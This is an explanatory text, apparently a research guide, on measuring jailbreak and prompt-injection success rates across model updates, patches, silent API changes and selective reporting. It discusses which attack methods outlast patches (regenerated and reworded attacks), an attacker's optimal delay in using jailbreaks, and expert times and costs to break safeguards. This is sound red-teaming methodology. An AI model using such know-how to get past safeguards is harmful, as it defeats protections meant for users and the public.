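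A preliminary review of nine developers' reports, the newest from May 2025, found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% with an interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. Readers can therefore estimate how often a prompt draws at least one harmful response in five attempts, but not how often a single attempt does.

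## Repeating the measurement as models are updated

Suppose the tester sends the same 200 attacks to chatbot B six months later, and B gives away 20% of the endings instead of 30%. The tester can use McNemar's test to compare two dates, as well as two targets, and so check whether chance could explain the fall. But a fall too large for chance doesn't prove that the same model now resists the attacks better, because the name may now refer to a different model, or the tester's judge may have changed.

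### What can change behind one name

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons why a provider might change a model that customers use through an API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. The provider may train the weights further, for example to block a new jailbreak. It may also store them at lower precision (quantisation) to save money, or switch to a lighter model when traffic is heavy.

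The weights can also stay the same while other parts of the system change. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. Providers can also change their filters and the default temperature, which applies when the tester doesn't set one. Faults in the software that runs a model have similar effects. Bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their worst and went unnoticed for weeks.

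A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Other model names are meant to move from one version to the next. The name gpt-3.5-turbo led to that snapshot until 16 February 2024 and then to a newer one, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. An attack success rate measured under a moving name describes what an ordinary customer meets on a given day, whereas testing a snapshot lets other people repeat the test on the same model, at least for a while.

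Even when a model's name includes a version number, the host can send requests to a different model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company listed the switch in its public changelog, but a tester who didn't read it could have kept collecting responses under the old name.

### Detecting changes that nobody announces

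A tester can look for silent changes by comparing new responses with old ones, or with responses from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten responses to each of 25 prompts from each source. They count how often two responses have the same token in the same position. If responses from different sources match less often than responses from the same source, the models probably differ. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate the gap each time.

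With the false positive rate set at 5%, this test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically missed these changes about a quarter of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a difference only between 32-bit and 16-bit precision. In a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap of one model for another except within the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of swaps.

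Gao and colleagues then tested four Llama models in the summer of 2024 across 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one company. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's released weights. On one task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A transfer study therefore needs to identify each target by its hosting company as well as its model name.

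*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from the same test. For 8-bit versions of smaller models, the test's power was usually close to 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For larger models, its power fell to that level when only 20% of the responses came from the quantised version. Classifiers trained to tell original from quantised models by their text were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Checking for identical output doesn't work either, because even at temperature 0, none of the services' responses to 100 prompts exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

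A provider that wants to avoid detection can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests companies that resell access to models and estimates what share of requests they divert to something else.

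Repeated checks need a low false positive rate. At 5%, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year on a model that never changed, and an hourly test would raise more than 400.

Log-probability tracking uses few enough tokens to run every hour. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the tester compares their averages. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by only one step of further training. The score below is the AUROC, here the probability that a changed model looks more different from the original than an unchanged one does.

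| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty intervals for the first two overlap, so the clear advantage of tracking over the algebra questions is that it is cheaper. Its main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

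*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output text alone. At temperature 0, a model usually starts its response to a given input with the same token every time, but for some inputs two tokens are almost exactly tied and either may appear. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. The researchers found such inputs for about three-quarters of 131 endpoints by trying short random prompts.

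Each check then collects three responses to each of five tied inputs. One input would not be enough, because with an even tie between two tokens, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this on all five inputs is about 1 in 1,000. The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method flagged eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirected Mistral model.

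None of these methods measures how a change affects attack success. An alarm may come from new hardware that makes no difference to refusals. A missed change is more serious for a transfer study, and could happen if a new filter blocked only suspicious requests, since the response to "x" would be unchanged. A detector is useful for deciding when to run an extra round of attacks, but the absence of an alarm is no reason to skip a planned one.

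### The drop of February 2024

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later published as JailbreakRadar, tested jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internals on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, the success rate of every attack except PAIR fell around 16 February 2024, the day the name gpt-3.5-turbo moved to the new snapshot. Jailbreak texts written by people largely stopped working, as did most attacks that encode or translate the request. GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, which use the target's responses to search for a working prompt, held fairly steady.

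The results for GPT-4 changed little over the same period, apart from small declines for two attacks. The name "GPT-4" referred to the same snapshot throughout, so the model served as an accidental control. If the judge or the procedure had changed in February, the GPT-4 results should have changed too. It is therefore fairly safe to attribute the drop to the new GPT-3.5 snapshot.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised these 160 requests as often harmless, and GPT-3.5 fulfilled 44% of them when asked plainly. A new snapshot may therefore have changed the answers to requests that did not need to be refused.

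Small fluctuations continued after the switch, and Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept making minor updates. The fluctuations could also be due to chance, because Larsen found that verdicts can vary between responses even at temperature 0. If 10% of these 160 requests had an even chance of succeeding each time, the success rate would often move by two or three points between rounds without any update.

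### Comparing dated versions

The February comparison didn't require months of waiting, because a tester can run both snapshots side by side while the provider still offers them. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen this way in *Robustness Over Time*, published in IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security. They measured resistance to jailbreaks, accuracy on classification questions with adversarial wording, and the ability to pick a correct answer over an invented one. They ran each task three times.

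Newer versions were not consistently more robust. Of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots, the middle one, from November 2023, resisted jailbreaks best. The third of four GPT-4 snapshots had the highest refusal rate under all three jailbreak methods. The newest GPT-4o version was generally more resistant than earlier GPT-4o versions. The newest 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also refused more than its predecessors, but the newest 32-billion-parameter one did worse under attack than earlier versions.

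This study used the jailbreak methods GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, the same three whose success rates had held steady through the February switch. The choice of attacks can determine whether an update looks like an improvement. Tests using only these three would have shown little improvement in GPT-3.5 that month, while tests using only hand-written jailbreaks would have shown a large one.

The Llama results need more caution. Every version refused nearly 100% of the plain harmful requests, even the original Llama, which had no safety training. The judge may therefore have been counting useless answers as refusals. Comparing such a model with a later chat version gives little evidence of whether updates improve resistance.

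The study also summarises each model by its performance drop rate, which for jailbreaks is

(refusal rate when asked plainly − refusal rate under attack) / refusal rate when asked plainly

A model can score well on this measure because it refuses few plain requests. The oldest GPT-4 snapshot refused only 53.7% of them, which is the main reason its refusal rate dropped relatively little under PAIR and TAP. It still refused less often under those attacks than any other version. As with the transfer ratio, the drop should be reported alongside the refusal rates with and without the attack.

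Models that were more resistant to jailbreaks sometimes performed worse on other tasks. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 correctly classified only 19% of unaltered sentences as positive or negative. The other two snapshots scored 87% and 74%, and guessing would have scored about 50%. The November snapshot often didn't follow the required answer format, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that it misunderstood the sentences. Liu and colleagues also gave a Qwen2 model extra safety training, which made it more resistant to jailbreaks but less accurate on three sets of classification questions.

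They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weekly, but only with the classification questions, because repeating every attack would have taken too long. GPT-3.5's results shifted in the same week of February 2024, with accuracy on unaltered questions falling in three of the five tests and rising in one. So the snapshot that looked safer in the fortnightly jailbreak series had also become worse at some ordinary tasks.

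### Frozen attack sets

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz adapt their prompts to the target, so using them to compare model versions mainly measures how well the search works on each version. A frozen attack set gives every model the same texts. The 2,679 prompt injections that Dziemian and colleagues selected from their competition can be used as a frozen set. The researchers keep most of the texts private but offer to run the full set on other models on request, so results for later models can be added to the same series.

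Two features of the project complicate repeated measurement. The researchers share attacks with the companies whose models they broke, to help improve defences. If a company trains on those attacks, a low success rate on its next model would be weak evidence about how well it resists new ones. The researchers also expect any fixed set of attacks to go out of date quickly, and they plan to run competitions with new scenarios every quarter.

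Results from a new set of attacks start a new series unless somebody runs both the old and new sets on the same model. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the old attacks and, in the same month, on 35% of the new ones. If its successor fails on 30% of the new attacks, it has improved on the earlier model, but a chart that joined the old 20% to the new 30% would make it look worse.

Maple and colleagues face the same problem with the MLCommons benchmark. They keep its attacks secret, partly so that developers can't tune their models to them, and describe version 1.0 as a fixed point for later comparisons. Version 1.1 is due to cover a wider range of attacks and improve the human labelling process. Either change could alter a model's score even if the model stayed the same, so at least a few models should be tested on both versions.

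### Retired models and fixed controls

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it. Anyscale, one of the hosting companies that Gao and colleagues tested, withdrew its endpoints in August 2024. Researchers can still reanalyse any saved responses, but they can't collect new ones or try new attacks. A transfer rate measured on a retired model is a historical record, and failing to reproduce it on the model's successor doesn't show that the original measurement was wrong.

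Open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't have this problem, because a tester who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same model years later. Such a model makes a good control, since any change in its attack success rate must come from the tester's own procedure. The best control is a model on which the attacks succeed about half the time. If they always failed, the rate would stay at zero even if the judge became stricter.

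The tester has to run the control on their own machines, because a company hosting an open-weight model may change it. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, and 34 of them involved open-weight models hosted by companies. These models made up most of the endpoints, but they also appeared to change more often. Based on the counts for each provider, they changed about once per year of monitoring, while closed models at OpenAI, xAI and Azure changed about once every four years. The second rate rests on only three changes, and the providers confirmed none of the 37. The tester should also keep the software version, numerical precision and type of hardware the same, since all of these can slightly alter a model's output.

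### Planning the rounds

Before the first round, the tester fixes the requests, the attack texts, the system prompt, the temperature, the maximum length of a response and the number of responses per request. The tester also fixes the exact version of the judge and its instructions. Each round then uses the same dated snapshot of the target, the control, and a set of harmless requests. For chatbot B, these could be questions about a novel's setting or its detective. Two rounds might give:

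| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Endings B gives away under attack | 30% | 20% |
| Harmless questions B answers | 96% | 81% |
| Endings the control gives away under attack | 50% | 49% |

The control's results hardly changed, so the judge and the settings probably didn't cause B's decline. But B now refuses many more harmless questions, which suggests it has become more likely to refuse to discuss novels in general. Some of the harmless questions should use the attack's wording, to detect a model that has merely learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak.

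If the control had fallen to 40%, the tester would have to find the fault before drawing any conclusion about B. The tester could not safely correct B's result by subtracting the control's ten-point fall from B's, because a judge's scoring can shift more on one model's responses than on another's.

The control's success rate normally changes a little between rounds. If the probability of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 200 requests, an unchanged model's rate can differ by about 8 points between two rounds with one response per request. Collecting ten responses per request reduces this to about 2.5 points. Running the first round twice shows how large the variation is in practice.

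The tester should save every response, because the judge may disappear too. Suppose the provider retires the judge in June. The old judge had put B's March rate at 30%, and its replacement puts the September rate at 20%. The tester runs the new judge on the saved March responses and gets 24%. The ten-point fall then splits into two parts:

20% − 30% = (20% − 24%) + (24% − 30%)

Only four points come from the change in B's responses, and the other six come from the change of judge. Running an open-weight judge on the tester's machine avoids this problem, but a new version of B may write in a style that the same judge misclassifies more often. Each round therefore needs a new sample of human labels.

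When a provider releases a new snapshot, the tester should run the attacks on both the old and new ones in the same round while both are available, so that the comparison doesn't depend on conditions staying the same between rounds. If most customers use an alias that the provider redirects to newer snapshots, the alias should have its own line on the chart, with the date of each run and the snapshot it pointed to at the time.

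The schedule also has to be affordable. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day on general benchmarks, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Frequent full rounds of attacks would cost much more than running a cheap change detector every day and a full round every few months, with an extra round after each alarm or announced update.

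## Telling a patch from a real gain in robustness

Even when the judge and settings stay the same, the success rate of old attacks can fall for two reasons. The provider may have made the model harder to attack in general, or it may have patched the model to block only the attacks it knew about. A patch helps because many would-be attackers only copy what they find online, but it offers little protection against someone who can write a new attack.

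### Four responses to a published attack

Suppose someone publishes a template that gets chatbot B to give away the endings of detective novels. B's provider could block the exact published text. It could train a filter, or B itself, to recognise the template with any novel's title filled in. It could write hundreds of variations on the template and train B to refuse them all. Or it could weaken the whole class of attacks, for example by having a second model check every answer for the culprit's name before the user sees it.

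A tester outside the company can't see which of these happened, but can learn a lot by sending B four kinds of attack: the original text, close variants (the same template with some words changed), regenerated attacks (newly made by the same method against the current version of B), and unrelated attacks that use a different method.

| Provider's response | Original | Close variants | Regenerated attacks | Unrelated attacks |
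|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the exact text | Fails | Work | Work | Unchanged |
| Recognises the template | Fails | Some work | Work | Unchanged |
| Trains on variants | Fails | Mostly fail | Work, perhaps less often | Little changed |
| Weakens the whole class | Fails | Fail | Mostly fail | May work less often |

The original attack fails in every row, so rerunning it can't show which response the provider chose. Regenerated attacks are more informative, because only the last response should stop most of them. The rows are simplified, since a provider may do several of these things at once, and training on a wide enough range of variants may weaken the whole class of attacks.

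Each repeat round already includes harmless questions in the attack's wording, which also help tell a patch from a real gain in robustness. If B answers a harmless question when it is asked plainly but refuses it inside the old template, B or its filter is reacting to the template.

### Old jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI seems to have patched GPT-3.5 in this way in 2023. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites. They tested prompts from the 11 main families on three dated snapshots of the model, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules prohibit.

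| Snapshot | Asked plainly | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The baseline rate hardly moved, so the November snapshot had not become more likely to refuse these questions in general. But on average, putting a jailbreak prompt in front of a question now made the model much less likely to answer than asking the question alone.

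Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, into the templates that had stopped working. The November snapshot still refused to answer. This suggests that the templates themselves triggered the refusals, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The test doesn't show whether the safeguard was a separate filter or something the model had learned in training.

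Close variants behaved roughly as predicted in the table of responses. Rewording the templates by machine, or adding typing errors, raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, and one version of the best prompt reached 85.7%. It took seven to ten rewordings on average to beat the original prompt, so the higher rates may partly come from having several tries. Even 39% is slightly below the 41.6% success rate for asking plainly, so although the variants often got past the block, on average they didn't improve the attacker's chances.

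The researchers also tested 129 prompts from smaller, less popular families. The average success rate of these prompts fell from 64.4% in March to 16.2% in November, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. A safeguard that detects well-known templates would probably miss a few obscure templates.

Customers who used gpt-3.5-turbo, a name that points to different model versions over time, probably didn't get the patch until the name switched versions in February 2024. Hand-written jailbreaks stopped working in Chu and colleagues' tests at that point.

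### Regenerated attacks on the same snapshots

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) tested the same three snapshots with a fixed selection of Shen and colleagues' prompts and with attacks generated anew each time by an automatic method that rewords the question until the target answers it. The fixed prompts succeeded on 77.2% of 390 questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The regenerated attacks succeeded on more than 80% each time.

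The 51.3% and Shen and colleagues' 10.3% are for the same snapshot but count different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Takemoto tried 24 prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked, while the 10.3% is an average over prompts.

Many of the questions were also fairly innocent, such as which stocks to buy for the highest returns. The fixed prompts got answers to all 30 questions asking for legal opinions, but the November snapshot answered 26 of those without an attack when asked up to 25 times each. On the 30 questions about illegal activity, which it never answered without an attack, the fixed prompts succeeded on 10% and the regenerated attacks on 60%. On a separate list of 50 harmful requests, the rates were 8% and 80%.

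OpenAI had therefore not weakened this class of attack much, if at all. But Takemoto's method was new, and the last snapshot predates its publication, so the steady success rate is for an attack unknown to OpenAI. It does not measure how well the method would have survived a patch aimed at it. Unlike the fixed prompts, the method also had up to 25 tries with feedback from the target.

In Takemoto's results for other models, the fixed prompts also did worse than plain asking on GPT-4 (35.4% against 46.9%) and on Google's Gemini-Pro (45.6% against 55.9%). Takemoto's explanation is that people had written many of the prompts for GPT-3.5. Since a badly matched attack can also score below the baseline, a score that low is not enough to diagnose a patch, which is why the harmless-question test is worth running.

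Quoting the 68.5% from March as a current rate at the end of the year would have greatly overstated the danger from those prompts. New attacks still worked on about four-fifths of the questions, so using the 10.3% to measure how safe GPT-3.5 had become would have understated the danger.

An old attack success rate can stay accurate for much longer on an open-weight model. As Maple and colleagues note, nobody can patch such a model centrally. The attack keeps working on every copy already downloaded, unless whoever runs that copy adds a filter.

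### Fixes to current models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without being redesigned for each. With the safeguards on, the best one succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI added further protections, it succeeded on none.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards too, over several rounds, with OpenAI making improvements in between. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. The fall from 10% to 0% is therefore good evidence that OpenAI fixed the attack it had found, and weak evidence about the next attack. (The institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the filters' verdicts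 as they happened. An ordinary attacker can't, and would presumably need longer.)

In the prompt injection results from the same system card, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of a set of known attacks that reached it through connectors, its links to other services. It resisted only 69.7% of a set of stronger attacks in much the same format, which came through search and function calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, resisted 100% and 91.0%. The large improvement appears only on the stronger set, because GPT-5.4 already resisted nearly all the attacks in the older one. The two sets go through different tools, so novelty may not explain the whole gap between them.

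For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI both reran jailbreaks from earlier testing (regression testing) and ran new rounds of automated attacks. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's training may have included those jailbreaks or similar ones, so the new rounds are a better guide to how it will handle new attacks.

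Providers can patch a system so quickly that an attack result is out of date before it is published. When the US centre CAISI reported attacks on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic had CAISI and the UK institute test successive versions of its safeguards and used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. A quick fix can also leave the final system untested. According to The Decoder, the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version of the system.

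A detector that recognises known attacks also gets worse with time if nobody updates it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreak prompts from 2023 and ran it on prompts from the following nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new prompts replaced old ones. Retesting the detector on only the first month's prompts would not have shown this rise, because neither the detector nor those prompts had changed.

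Piet and colleagues cut the share of jailbreaks the detector missed from about 4% to 0.3% by retraining it every week on its own verdicts. Both figures are for a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining worked because the new prompts mostly resembled earlier ones, and the detector still missed some very different attacks. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, so a real filter could become outdated faster.

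### Comparing disclosed and withheld attacks

A tester who finds several attacks can measure the effect of disclosure by reporting only some of them to the provider. Suppose the tester has 40 templates that work on chatbot B. The tester picks 20 at random to disclose and measures each group's success rate. The tester then sends the 20 to the provider, waits for the fix, and measures both groups again with the same requests and judge.

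| | Before disclosure | After the fix | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed templates | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Withheld templates | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The withheld templates show roughly what would have happened without the disclosure. Their 10-point fall may come from a general gain in robustness, or from a change in the judge or the settings. The rest of the fall in the disclosed group is specific to disclosure:

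(60 − 10) − (55 − 45) = 40 points

Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that the disclosed templates would also have fallen by 10 points if the tester had kept them secret. That is plausible if the tester chose which templates to disclose at random, but not if the tester disclosed the most successful ones, because templates that come top in one run have usually had some luck and tend to do worse in the next. If the disclosed group would have scored only 50% in an immediate repeat, chance accounts for 10 points of its fall, and the effect of disclosure is 30 points instead of 40.

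The calculation also goes wrong when withheld templates resemble disclosed ones. Suppose half of the withheld templates are rewordings of disclosed ones and fall from 55% to 35% because of the patch, while the other half stay at 55%. The withheld group's average still falls 10 points to 45%, but the whole drop comes from patching the disclosed templates. The tester would mistake it for a general gain in robustness and underestimate the effect of disclosure. To avoid this, the tester should first sort the templates into families, then disclose or withhold whole families.

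Withheld attacks are hard to keep secret because every attack the tester sends to a commercial model passes through the provider's computers, and the provider may study suspicious traffic. Somebody else may also find the same attack and report it. As a precaution, the tester can split the withheld group and send half of it to B only after the fix. If that half succeeds more often than the half sent earlier, B's provider probably learned of some of the attacks from the first measurement.

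The two groups should also start from similar success rates. A withheld group that started at 8% could not fall by 50 points, however good the fix was. Because the provider patches templates, the sample size is the number of templates, not the number of requests. If the change in success rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimate of 40 points from 20 templates in each group has a margin of error of about 16 points.

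Delaying the report of a dangerous attack leaves people exposed to it, so this experiment suits only fairly mild attacks and short delays. Maple and colleagues recommend considering how severe a weakness is, how well it transfers and whether anyone can patch it when deciding what to release. A tester who follows similar rules would report the worst attacks immediately and randomly choose which of the other reports to delay. The result would apply only to the milder attacks, which the provider may be slower to fix.

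### Patches that arrive during a test

A provider may patch the target halfway through a run. If 60% of the 100 attacks sent before the patch succeed and 10% of the 100 sent after it succeed, the overall rate is 35%, which is wrong for both versions of the system. A tester who sends the attacks in random order and records the time of each can easily see a sudden drop and report the two periods separately. It's better still if the provider agrees not to change the system during the test.

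When fast patching is one of the safeguards, though, switching it off makes the system look weaker than it is. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through this problem for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains both its model and its filters on jailbreaks that the filters caught, people posted online, or bounty hunters submitted. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price drops to what a novice might pay.

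In a test of this system, a hired attacker who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request on the list in one afternoon, before the next patch. A real criminal could use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the work happens away from the computer. The test would therefore exaggerate how useful the jailbreak is. Clymer and colleagues propose patching after 24 hours or after a set number of successful requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most answers a real criminal could use in a day. If it is five and the list has 100 requests, the hired attacker gets five answers before the patch instead of 100.

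A test may turn up too few jailbreaks to measure how well patching works. For such cases, Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak found and giving each variation to a different attacker, which makes the estimate steadier. But variations on one jailbreak probably share its weaknesses, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten jailbreaks discovered separately.

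### The half-life of a jailbreak

It's tempting to summarise all this as a half-life, the time after which a jailbreak has an even chance of having stopped working. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses one to work out when an attacker should use a new jailbreak. If the half-life is h months, the chance that the jailbreak still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Waiting has an advantage, however, because later models can do more for the attacker. The essay assumes that the value of a working jailbreak rises by its original amount every τ months, where τ is the time in which AI capabilities double. The expected value of waiting is then

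U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

It is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that value is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, so the best delay is a little over four months for a jailbreak with a half-life of six months and 13 months for one with a half-life of a year. If the half-life is below about three months, the best delay is zero.

If attackers do behave like this, public attacks are weaker than the ones held in reserve, and tests built from public attacks understate the risk. That worry is reasonable, but the essay assumes the half-life rather than estimating it from data. For comparison, it cites a median of about five years before somebody finds and discloses a secret flaw in ordinary software. Providers replace their models much more often than that, so the figure may be a poor guide to jailbreaks.

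Steady decay also fits the GPT-3.5 results badly. The average success rate fell from 68.5% to 10.3% in the 250 days between the dates of the first and last snapshots, which would be a half-life of about three months. At that pace the June snapshot should have had a rate of about 31%, but its actual rate was 67.1%. Nothing much happened for months, and then a new snapshot stopped most of the prompts together. (An average success rate isn't quite the same as the share of jailbreaks that still work, but 71% of the prompts fell below 10% in that one step.)

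A single half-life also hides the effect of disclosure. An attack may survive several new models if it stays secret, but last only a day once it is reported. To estimate survival properly, researchers would need to test many attacks on several dates, record when the provider learned of each, and analyse the known and secret ones separately.

### Time and money to a working jailbreak

Another approach is to give skilled attackers a target and measure how long they take to break it by any method. The result doesn't depend on a fixed set of attacks, so blocking a known attack adds only the time attackers need to find another.

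The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both had safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

Some of that increase may still be due to patching. The attack on the first system was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else spent inventing it. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new attack. If the first system's maker had only blocked the public attack, the time would have risen from 10 minutes to however long it took to invent a new one, which might have been one hour or six. Timing a second search on the first system, with public attacks ruled out, would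 show how much of the increase came from patching. The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, which is plausible, but the comparison is based on one search for each system.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a time means little unless the tester names the kind of request. Davies also says that the team's methods become more sophisticated whenever defenders make progress. Seven hours for an experienced team may therefore indicate a harder target than seven hours for the same team a year earlier.

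The effort an attack takes can be measured in money instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and its estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. But the UK institute often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. The results are compatible because the institute's experts had inside information about the safeguards and attacked versions that OpenAI was still improving.

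The $14,000 is a lower limit, since no attack succeeded for less. A time can also be a lower limit, when a team gives up before succeeding. If three of five teams find a jailbreak in 3, 5 and 9 hours and the other two give up after 40, counting those two as 40 hours would make the average too low. The median is still 9 hours, however much longer those two teams would have needed.

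## Selection of attacks, targets and examples for publication

Researchers usually choose which attacks, settings, targets and requests to show before they publish a transfer rate. Each choice can change the rate even if every count behind it is correct.

### The best of 20 attack strings

Suppose a tester makes 20 attack strings on chatbot A and tries each one on chatbot B with the same 25 detective novels. Every string has a true transfer rate of 20%, so each one gets chatbot B to reveal 5 endings on average, but by chance some strings get 3 and others 8. The tester then publishes the string that got the most endings.

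Let F(k) be the probability that a single string gets k endings or fewer. If the strings succeed or fail independently,

P(the best string gets k or fewer) = F(k)^20

F(7) is 0.891 and its 20th power is 0.10, so the top-scoring string gets at least 8 endings (32%) nine times in ten. On average it gets 8.95 endings, or about 36%. On 25 new novels the same string averages 20%, because it is no better than the other 19.

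An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the best string. The 95% Wilson interval for 9 successes in 25 starts at 20.2%, just above the true rate. The best string gets 9 or more successes in about 62% of such experiments, so its interval misses the true rate more often than not.

A rough formula shows what the inflation depends on:

expected best ≈ p + m × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true rate, n is the number of requests, and m grows slowly with the number of strings (0.56 for two, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100). With 250 requests instead of 25, the best of 20 strings would score only about 25%. The inflation is also smaller if all the strings succeed on the same easy requests, because their scores are similar.

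Few papers help readers tell whether the highest attack success rate reported was due to luck. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) lists three years of papers that measure attack success rates, and finds that only about 5% of them include statistical tests of how those rates vary.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

Testers can legitimately report the best of several attack strings if they choose it on one set of requests, report its success rate on another, and say how many strings they tried. Suppose half of the 20 strings have a true success rate of 10% and the other half 30%. The best-scoring string would show about 44% on the first 25 requests and 30% on fresh ones. The second set removes the part of the score due to luck but keeps the real improvement over the 20% average. It can be used only once, because a tester who dislikes the result and goes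 back for another string is then selecting on the second set too.

If the claim is about models in general, the targets have to be new as well. For each attack in the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues compared settings on about 15 development requests and three models, kept the settings that worked best, and left those requests out of the results. They meant to leave out the three models too, but one of them, a small Qwen model, is among the eight they tested. One attack had also used it to write prompts. They noticed the overlap after the run and disclosed it. They calculated that dropping that attack would lower the Qwen model's rate by at most a tenth of its distance from 100%, which is 6 points for a rate of 40%. This limit doesn't cover the other ten attacks, whose settings they also chose partly based on results from this model.

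Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, measured how much selecting prompts can raise the success rate on new targets. They generated a pool of jailbreak prompts with existing methods, ranked them by how many of four small development models they worked on, and kept the top 500. On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, against 53.1% for 500 prompts picked at random. The ten models played no part in the selection, so the gain can't come from choosing prompts that happened to work on them.

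But the chosen prompts covered only 77.5% of the same 200 requests, while the random ones covered 95%. The share of the 200 requests that at least one prompt broke hardly changed (66.9% against 66.7%), so part of the gain probably came from dropping hard requests. A version of the selection that had to keep every request still reached 73.3%.

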